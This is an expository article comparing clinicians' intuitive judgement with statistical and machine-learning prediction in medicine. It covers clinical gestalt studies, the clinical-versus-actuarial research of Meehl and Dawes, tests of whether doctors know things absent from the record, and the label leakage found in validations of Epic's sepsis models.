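Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues largely avoided this circularity in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (2025). In Basel, senior doctors looked briefly at 444 patients with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs, then rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10 before seeing any blood results or scans. Laboratory evidence and a panel of experts, who did not know the ratings, later determined what each patient had.

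The median mark was 8.2 for patients with a bacterial infection and 2.3 for those with a viral one. The AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the better of two common blood markers of infection and 0.65 for a score based on vital signs. The study covered only weekday daytime arrivals at one hospital, and 334 of the 850 eligible patients declined to take part.

The same doctors were much worse at predicting death. They judged 82 patients more likely than not to die within 30 days, and 16 of these died. They missed 12 other deaths.

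Doctors in Tanzania did better at ranking patients by risk of death. In *Modified systemic inflammatory response syndrome and provider gestalt predicting adverse outcomes*, emergency staff sorted children under five by how ill they seemed. None of the 97 judged healthy died in hospital, compared with 1.8% of those judged mildly ill, 4.9% of those judged moderately ill and 30.6% of those judged severely ill.

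Impressions therefore predict illness, at least in emergency departments. But doctors base them partly on information that is also in the record, such as a fast pulse, so a high AUC does not prove that doctors know anything the record lacks.

### When to trust a fast judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a way to predict which impressions will be reliable. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had spent his studying experts such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

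They accept the view that skilled intuition is recognition. A nurse recognises that a baby is ill in much the same way as a child recognises that an animal is a dog. This can work only under two conditions:

- **Valid cues.** The situation must contain signs with a stable relation to what happens next, even if the expert cannot name them.
- **A chance to learn them.** The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

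Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. At first, the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and drew up a list of signs. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings at another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. Detailed questioning had therefore put part of the nurses' tacit knowledge into words.

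Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them. His predictions came true because he acted on them, as happens with self-fulfilling prediction models.

Emergency medicine partly meets the conditions. Very ill patients show physical signs, and staff see within minutes whether a treatment works. But emergency doctors hand their patients over and may never hear the final diagnosis unless they look it up. This could explain the results from Basel. Doctors can often learn whether an infection was bacterial, because tests often show this within days, but they are much less likely to hear that a patient died three weeks later.

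General practice offers less chance to learn. At the rate in the Flemish study, a doctor who saw 500 sick children a year would meet about three serious infections. This may be why experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'. But general practitioners see many children who are not seriously ill, and Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that gut feeling depends mainly on knowing what is normal.

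Expertise also varies by task within a profession. A review that Kahneman and Klein discuss listed physicians and nurses as having genuine expertise in some tasks but not others. It listed psychiatrists and clinical psychologists only among the professions without genuine expertise. Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they are expert in, because a mistaken intuition can feel the same as a correct one.

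### Tacit skill and learning from examples

Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write rules, because people can do many things that they cannot explain well enough to program. The economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox in 2014.

Machine learning does not need people to explain how they make a judgement. Programs learned to recognise cats in photographs and tumours on scans from examples, although nobody could write down the rules for either task. In both cases, the program worked from the same image as the person.

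Tacitness alone therefore does not explain why a model would miss what the nurse noticed. Let $X$ be the record, $C$ the signs that the nurse perceives, and $Y = 1$ if the patient deteriorates. With enough examples that include both $X$ and $C$, a program could learn how they relate to $Y$ without anyone stating a rule. With the record alone, the best possible estimate is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \sum_c P(Y=1 \mid X, C=c)\,P(C=c \mid X)$$

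This is the average risk over all the signs that patients with this record might show. If we take the nurse's worry as a summary of the signs, the average for the 100 pneumonia patients is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. The model cannot do better because it never receives $C$.

Some researchers have tried to supply part of the missing input. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* notes that clinicians judge patients partly by their faces and bodies, and applies machine learning to the face. Nurses cannot describe $C$, but that does not settle how much of it cameras and microphones could capture in ordinary care, which is a practical question.

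### How physicians defend clinical intuition

Some physicians think this answer misses the point. In *Why artificial intelligence in medicine cannot replace clinical intuition*, Terracciano (2026) describes a night as a trainee in a children's hospital. A teenage boy had arrived with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. His blood tests were improving, and he knew his name, the date and where he was. But his eyes were glazed, his speech was very slightly slurred, and he was unusually still. Senior colleagues thought he was just tired. Terracciano insisted that something was wrong. By morning the boy's brain had swollen, and he was in intensive care on a breathing tube.

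Terracciano compares the patient's chart to song lyrics, which can be written down and shared but leave out most of what makes the song affect people. In his view, clinicians build a model of the world through their senses, whereas a language model learns only how people describe the world. He argues that a program trained on charts still lacks the experience of being in the room with a patient.

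This argument is mostly about input, so it supports the claim that models lack $C$ more than the claim that no machine could learn to use it. Terracciano describes the glazed eyes, the slurred speech and the stillness in his essay, and someone could have typed them into the chart that night, although another reader might not have known how much weight to give them. He also remembers this case because he was right, and he does not say how often a similar feeling proved wrong.

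His other evidence is a test of an AI health tool that underestimated the urgency of more than half of true emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis. But he adds that the tool's reasoning often identified the danger, and its reply reassured the patient anyway. In those cases the written description contained enough information to identify the danger, so the failure had another cause.

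Ofri makes a similar argument about individuals. When she saw an 86-year-old patient across the waiting room, she knew from something about his breathing or his expression that she would have to admit him to hospital. She argues that an AI tool evaluates a statistical average of 86-year-old men with heart failure, diabetes and gout. The formula above also gives an average, but over people who share his whole record, which is a much narrower group. Ofri noticed a change from how he had usually looked over almost 25 years. A model could learn to detect such a change only if someone had recorded his usual appearance.

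In *Dr AI will see you now* (2025), the anaesthesiologist Dworkin defines judgement as the step back from a general concept to the individual case. He argues that AI works only with words, which are abstractions, and "can never get behind the words". If he is right, giving AI more input would not help. But his premise does not hold for programs that work directly from scans or photographs.

Dworkin's examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a patient with a history of drug abuse denied having taken cocaine in the past day. Recent cocaine use can make an anaesthetic dangerous. Dworkin suspected he was lying and told him that he would die if he was, and the man admitted he had taken it. A camera in the room would not have captured the cocaine use beforehand, because it came out only when a doctor doubted the man's first answer.

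A program can ask questions too. The book Dworkin was reviewing, by the researcher Charlotte Blease, cites studies in which patients found it easier to talk to AI than to doctors and so revealed more. The man's history of drug abuse would also normally be in his record, which could prompt a program to ask him again.

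## Testing whether clinicians know something the record does not

The argument from data requires clinicians' judgement to improve predictions after a model has used everything in the record, not merely to predict illness by itself. Researchers can measure this improvement. They have compared clinicians with formulas for about a century, and most results favour the formulas.

### A century of formulas against clinicians

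In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break their parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the predictions from this simple sum with those of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men classed as safe by Burgess's method, 86% kept to their parole, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Of the men classed as likely violators, 51% broke their parole, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method had to produce a prediction for every man.

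The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported the same result in almost all of the nearly 100 comparisons made by then.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known meta-analysis, covered 136 comparisons on health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate (a gap of roughly five percentage points) in 46% of them, clinicians were clearly more accurate in under 6%, and the two were about equal in 48%. Another meta-analysis, of 48 comparisons, which Recht also reports, found that 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured clinicians.

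These figures only partly answer the argument from data. Meehl wanted to know who combines the same information better, whereas a doctor at the bedside has information that the model lacks. Studies that gave the clinicians extra information are more relevant, but they give the clinicians little support. In 1966 Sawyer reviewed comparisons in which the clinician had also interviewed the person, and still found no evidence in the clinicians' favour. In Grove and colleagues' data, clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

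But much of this research was about predicting behaviour, such as whether people would reoffend or succeed at law school, and an interviewer may learn little about that in an hour. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest that an emergency doctor looking at a very ill patient is better placed to make a sound judgement.

### Why formulas win on average

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition under Meehl's rules. Those rules require a question with a small set of possible answers, machine-readable data, and scoring of both sides on their average performance.

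Take all the patients with the same record $x$, and let $q_x$ be the share of them who fall ill. Someone gives each of them a risk of $p$. A common way to score the prediction is the squared difference between $p$ and what happened (1 for ill, 0 for well), where lower is better. The average score for the group is

$$q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)\,p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q_x$. The best prediction for these patients is therefore the rate at which similar patients fell ill, and calculating rates is what formulas do. This assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Recht warns that they often stop doing so within a few years, while medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades.

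A clinician can beat this score only by correctly dividing the group into patients at higher and lower risk. In the earlier example of 100 pneumonia patients with identical records, 10 deteriorated and a nurse was worried about 20. A model that assigns everyone a 10% risk gets a score of 0.09. Suppose the nurse instead assigns a 40% risk to those 20 patients and a 2.5% risk to the other 80.

| | Average squared error |
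|---|---|
| Model: 10% for everyone | 0.0900 |
| Nurse, if the worry is informative | 0.0675 |
| Nurse, if it is not | 0.1125 |

The nurse loses exactly as much by acting on an unfounded worry as she would gain by acting on a well-founded one. A clinician who often sees differences that aren't there will do worse than the formula, even if some of the other differences she sees are real.

Recht also points out that Meehl never wanted to replace clinicians. Meehl thought them indispensable for open-ended questions, and he accepted that someone may have to watch a patient's face and record the expression before a formula can use it. Blois similarly argued that computers help most once a doctor has narrowed the problem to a defined question.

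### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl's most famous example is Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A formula based only on his habits would still predict a 90% chance that he goes, while any sensible person would predict almost zero.

Doctors who defend clinical judgement tend to see their patients this way, and Meehl agreed that clinicians can notice such things. He replied that researchers can count how often a clinician who announces an exception is right. If the clinician does worse than the formula in those cases, the hospital should ignore the exceptions. The book ends with the claim that "always the actuary will have the final word".

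Real broken legs, meaning decisive facts that the formula lacks, are rare, so it is easy to see too many. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 800 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of the 200 it gets wrong have a real broken leg. A doctor spots all 20 and reverses the formula's answer for them. The doctor also reverses it for 80 other patients who only seem unusual. The formula was right about roughly 65 of those 80, so these reversals add 65 errors and correct 15. Although the doctor caught every real exception, the number of right answers falls from 800 to 770.

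If $r$ is the share of overrides in which the formula was wrong, each override changes the number of right answers by an average of

$$r - (1 - r) = 2r - 1$$

so overriding improves accuracy only if the doctor is right more than half the time when disagreeing. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians usually fall short of this. Left to themselves, they identify too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. They thought that clinicians who overrode formulas more sparingly might do better, but in 1989 nobody had studied this properly.

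### A test for information outside the record

A doctor can be less accurate than a formula and still know something that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two things, one recorded ($X$) and one that only the doctor sees ($U$):

$$Y = X + U + \text{noise}$$

The model uses $X$ precisely. The doctor uses both $X$ and $U$, but only crudely, noting whether each is high or low, and somewhat inconsistently. Under some conditions the model predicts better than the doctor, yet the doctor's opinion still contains information about $U$. Comparing their accuracy would not reveal that information.

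Alur and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis. Let $X$ be the record, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the clinician's judgement. The hypothesis is that, among patients with the same record, the judgement is unrelated to the outcome:

$$H_0:\quad Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

If the data contradict it, the clinician is using something that no model trained on $X$ could learn.

1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
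2. Count the clinician's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each patient gets the one the clinician made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out the share of these shuffled versions in which the clinician appears to have done at least as well as in reality. This share is the p-value.

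If the clinician relies only on the record, which patient in a pair gets which judgement is random, so swapping the judgements should not systematically change the number of errors. If the clinician also sees something the record leaves out, swapping will usually add errors.

Suppose there are 10 pairs with identical records. One patient in each pair is ill, and the doctor judges exactly one of the two to be ill. The doctor picks the right one in 9 of the 10 pairs. Someone guessing would be right in each pair half the time, so the chance of getting 9 or 10 right is

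$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

It would be hard to put this down to luck. With 8 right, the figure would be 5.5%, which is much less convincing. (Alur and colleagues' version counts a shuffled result that ties with the real one only about half the time, so it would give about 0.6% for 9 right.)

A pair provides evidence only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctor judged them differently. If both were ill, or the doctor admitted both, swapping the doctor's decisions does not change the number of errors. The test therefore needs many more pairs than the example suggests. Adding pairs means accepting less similar patients, and then the doctor may be responding to a recorded difference.

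### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine items: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home.

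The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had at least one of these outcomes.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
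|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors are much less accurate than the score, but accuracy treats an unnecessary admission and wrongly sending a patient home as equally serious. Per 1,000 patients, admitting only those who score above 7 would avoid about 350 unnecessary admissions but send home about 110 more people who went on to have a bad outcome. Few doctors would accept wrongly sending home one more patient for roughly every three admissions avoided.

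*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) reached a similar conclusion about diagnostic rules in general. Rules and clinicians probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a result positive, and which is better depends on the harm each kind of error does.

Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items. In 44 pairs, both the outcomes and the doctors' decisions differed, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them (p < 0.001). When the test used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of which did not match exactly, the doctors were right in 66 of the 70 pairs that differed in both ways. When it used only the 100 closest pairs, they were right in five of six (p = 0.061).

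So the doctors knew something that the nine items did not contain, but that information may have been elsewhere in the record. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, but they may be on a patient's drug list, and a model given the whole record could use them. The test doesn't separate what doctors notice in person from what they read elsewhere in the record.

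The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to have an urgent procedure than one at home, which would make admissions look better judged than they were. Alur and colleagues think this is a minor problem, because a specialist usually decided on the procedure and the data included patients who came back. But some patients may have gone to a different hospital instead.

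### Combining the doctor's judgement with a model

In a follow-up study of the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to use what the doctors knew. They first sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups that matched on all nine items. Most of the 669 resulting groups had only a handful of patients, which is too few to learn from.

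They then used a coarser grouping. They built a model whose predictions no simple decision tree, limited to three questions in a row, could improve much further, and grouped patients by its predictions. This gave seven groups of patients who look much the same to any model of that kind. Within each group, they fitted a line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision alone. The weight it gives to the decision is

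$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})}{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}$$

where the top line measures how closely the judgement and the outcome move together, and the bottom line measures how much the judgement varies.

For the 100 pneumonia patients, an informative worry gets a weight of 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375, the gap between a 40% risk and a 2.5% risk. The average squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0675. If the worry is uninformative, the weight is zero and the error stays at 0.09 instead of rising to 0.1125. The method learns from past cases how far to trust the nurse, so it avoids the errors caused by imaginary broken legs. Alur and colleagues proved that the error in each group falls by at least $4\,\text{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2$, apart from a small allowance for groups that are not perfectly uniform.

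Adding the doctors' decisions improved predictions for the bleeding patients only slightly. On the 724 patients held back for testing, the average squared error was 0.1362 with the decisions and 0.1442 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The decisions still predicted outcomes within groups of patients, and they were much more useful in one group than in the others.

The researchers therefore looked at policies that let doctors decide for some groups of patients and applied a fixed rule to others. One policy admitted everyone in the highest-risk group and left all other decisions to the doctors. It performed exactly as the doctors had, because they had admitted everyone in that group anyway, but it would protect a patient in that group from an occasional mistake.

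Another policy let the doctors decide only in the group where their judgement helped most, and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need admission, it cut the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it admitted only 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome, while guidelines expect at least 99%.

### Radiologists against eight X-ray models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared doctors with models given the same input. Three radiologists and eight of the best models from a public competition assessed 500 chest X-rays for signs of a partially or completely collapsed lung. The correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. On average, the radiologists and the models performed equally well.

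The averages concealed a large group of patients for whom the radiologists had something to add. For 148 of the 500 X-rays, all eight models reported a collapse. The published percentages imply that 42 of these patients had no collapse, and every model was wrong about all of them. The radiologists disagreed with the models about some of the 148, with these results:

| | Disagreed with the models | Rightly | Wrongly |
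|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

When the three radiologists disagreed with the models, they were right between 41% and 53% of the time, compared with 28% for someone disagreeing at random. Their judgement clearly contained information that the models' answers did not, so their disagreement was a good reason to doubt the models. It was not a good enough reason to overrule them, because doing so would have gained one right answer each with the first and third radiologists and lost nine with the second.

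A hospital would do better to let the radiologist's opinion change the estimated risk. On these figures, if all eight models predict a collapsed lung, the patient has a 72% chance of having one. If the first radiologist disagrees, the chance drops to 49%, which might justify another scan.

The radiologists in this study had only the X-ray to work from, so their advantage came from reading the image differently. Using other radiologists' votes as the right answer probably also favours the radiologists, because any mistake they tend to share would count as correct. The study used the models' yes-or-no answers, so a finer score from the same models might have picked out some of the 42.

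The same paper found a similar pattern in a non-medical task. People looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time and a model 72.2%, but the people's guesses still improved the model's predictions.

### Who should override whom

A clinician's judgement mixes information with noise, in proportions that vary from patient to patient. Noise can come from anything that affects the person deciding. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

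When the record makes the diagnosis clear, a doctor who disagrees with the model is more likely to have made a mistake than to have noticed something the record lacks. If the record is ambiguous, what the doctor observes in person may determine the diagnosis. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 have ambiguous records and 900 have clear ones, and the numbers of correct diagnoses are as follows.

| | Model alone | Doctor alone | Doctor decides ambiguous cases only |
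|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous records | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| 900 clear records | 855 | 810 | 855 |
| Total | 915 | 885 | 930 |

The doctor is less accurate than the model overall, so a hospital that looked only at the totals might leave the doctor out, which would lose it 15 right answers. Letting the doctor override the model on any record would be worse still, because the losses on clear records outweigh the gains on ambiguous ones.

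It therefore makes sense to give doctors the final decision where past cases show that disagreeing with the model helps, and to treat disagreement elsewhere as a reason to check again. The model can also prompt doctors to consider a test, as in the study of heart attack testing, where it identified high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

To find out where doctors' judgement helps, a hospital needs a record of what its doctors thought before they saw the model's prediction. Hospitals rarely have one, so the bleeding study had to use admissions as a substitute.

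Recht objects more broadly to settling the matter by averages, because doctors weigh benefits that no score includes and patients care about their own outcome rather than the average. He also warns that doctors who defer too often to software lose their expertise. If a rule made 86% of the admission decisions, doctors would get much less practice, and their judgement about the remaining 14% might get worse.

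Doctors also override models in different ways, so the best model for one doctor may not be the best for another. Alur, Raghavan and Shah describe one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients of 65 and over. The first needs a score that works well on patients with normal blood pressure, and the second needs one that works well on younger patients. They proved that a single model can come close to the best for both, but only if the developer knows roughly what kind of rule doctors use to decide when to ignore it.

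## Models that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A nurse who is worried about a patient may not record the worry, but may take his blood pressure every hour instead of every four hours. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, which detects a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The record doesn't mention either worry, but it does contain the extra readings and the test order, each with a time. The presence of these entries therefore indirectly reflects some of the clinicians' unrecorded judgement, an effect called informative presence.

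A model that learns from these traces can look accurate on past records but be of little use to staff, because much of its accuracy may come from what they already suspected.

### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Clinician-initiated data are entries that result from a clinician's decision, such as a non-routine test order, a referral or a prescription. A doctor's order for a troponin test is clinician-initiated, but the result is not, because it measures the patient's blood. An order for a routine morning blood count isn't clinician-initiated either, but an order for the same test in the middle of the night probably is.

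Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from clinicians' actions, without any measurements. They used hospital charges, the itemised list behind a patient's bill. One heart attack patient's first-day charges include an ECG, a chest X-ray, two troponin tests, aspirin and a blood thinner, but no test results, pulse or notes.

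The data covered 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model received each patient's age, sex, race, marital status and insurance, some details of the admission, and every charge up to the end of the first calendar day. The researchers compared it with an earlier model that other developers had built from the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

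| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these results close, and argue that a new model should beat the charges-only figures before anyone claims that it can guide a doctor's decisions. "Close" is a little generous for deaths. The charges-only model ranked the wrong patient first in 11% of pairs and the full-record model did so in 5%, so adding the rest of the record removed more than half of the errors. For return visits, it reduced the errors only from 29% to 23%.

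The comparison is also imperfect because the two models used different patients and hospitals, and several of the differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. It had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m., while the full-record model had 24 hours for every patient. The full-record model's developers also tuned it to each of two hospitals, using more than 200,000 hours of processor time. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained the charges model in under a day and used one version for all 973 hospitals.

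The study may overstate the importance of clinicians' suspicions in other ways. Some charges are routine, and the researchers could not tell which ones reflected a clinician's judgement. A charge for an intensive care bed also reveals a good deal about the patient's physical condition. A similar AUC does not prove that the full-record model relied on orders, because very ill patients have both more orders and worse results.

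Suppose a doctor orders a scan because she fears a blood clot in the lung, and the scan is clear. She can now rule out the clot, but a model that relies on the fact that she ordered the scan may still report a high risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that doctors may then change their normal care to find out why the model's prediction differs from their judgement, and their behaviour would no longer match the data the model was trained on.

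For some purposes, it doesn't matter where a model's accuracy comes from. A manager deciding how many nurses a hospital will need can use a forecast based on doctors' suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for planning and staffing.

### Label leakage and codes entered after discharge

Label leakage means training or testing a model on inputs that already reveal the answer it is meant to predict. Diagnosis codes can cause it. Hospitals usually finalise the codes for a stay after the patient has gone home, but in an old record they appear beside entries from the first day. A developer who overlooks the dates may use the codes to predict a condition that doctors had diagnosed before the coders entered them.

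Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and coders later enter a sepsis code for 40 of them and for 10 of the other 950. A model that used only the code would have an AUC of 0.89 on these records. Current patients on the ward don't have a code yet, so the model's AUC there would be 0.5.

Codes can also leak information through the choice of patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a separate model on heart attack patients, and it predicted their outcomes better than the general model did. But they identified the heart attacks from the payment category, which a hospital assigns based on the final diagnoses and would not have on the day of admission, when it would have to choose a model. The researchers acknowledge that identifying the right patients in advance is a key challenge.

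Treatments are a subtler source of leakage. A doctor may prescribe antibiotics hours before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A model that uses the prescription gives its warning after a doctor has already decided to treat an infection, even though using it seems legitimate because it predates the official start of sepsis.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's reach helped it spread, since the company's record software covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, based partly on whether the patient has received antibiotics.

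The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), came three years later and covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

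Jercich also reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

A billing code doesn't show when sepsis began, and coders are unlikely to enter one unless a doctor has recognised the disease. Testing against codes therefore favours models that react to that recognition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for one sepsis prediction model range from 0.47 to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that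 the 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes.

An accurate warning helps little if it arrives too late. At two county emergency departments in 2023, the model's alerts had a median lead time of 0 minutes over 145,885 visits, so about half of them came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test counted as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

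The researchers took the model's highest score for each stay, but varied which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 has no clinical value because it includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative because both figures cover only predictions made before the official onset. The lower figure, which is no better than guessing, also leaves out predictions made after doctors had acted. Blood cultures had the largest effect, with an AUC of 0.53 for predictions made before the culture order, compared with 0.61 for those made before fluids.

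Some of the drop may have come from the harder task of predicting sepsis earlier, rather than from the model's dependence on doctors. The typical sepsis patient also had only 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of suspicion, against 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because the task was harder. This suggests that less than half of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model came from its use of orders. Either way, the Epic model's warnings added nothing to what the doctors already suspected.

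Hospitals used this model even though it was unreliable, as they did with the program that predicted costs. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

### What Epic's replacement achieves

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. Epic's own tests of the new version had found an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the results supported the company's figures.

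The new version was also much better at predicting sepsis before doctors had acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the old version in Kamran and colleagues' test, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

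The alerts remain a burden. When Wong and colleagues set the alert level to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

These figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, which excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and repeated antibiotics. If no doctor ever suspected sepsis, the patient counted as not having it, and a correct warning would have looked like a false alarm. Doctors could also see the new model's alerts, which might have prompted the orders that defined a case. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

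Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians when they tested the new version in 2024, on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis they had trained it on, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

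Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and reported no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. That conclusion is stronger than their results support. Their main definition dated sepsis from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so they had already excluded most predictions made after those orders, and removing the rest could change very little. The lactate order was a more independent check, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before it. Some of this drop may reflect a different mix of patients, since a measure that depends on how common sepsis is rose at the same time.

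The new model is clearly better than the old one and probably gives some warning before doctors act. How much warning it gives depends heavily on which orders count as a sign that a doctor has acted.

### Scoring only predictions made before anyone acted

The Epic studies suggest a rule for testing any model that is meant to alert clinicians: score only the predictions made before anyone acted on a suspicion. Let $s(t)$ be the patient's score at time $t$, $o$ the time when the patient meets the criteria for the disease, and $a$ the time of the first order that shows suspicion. The usual test grades each stay by

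$$\max_{t < o} s(t)$$

and the stricter test by

$$\max_{t < \min(a,\,o)} s(t)$$

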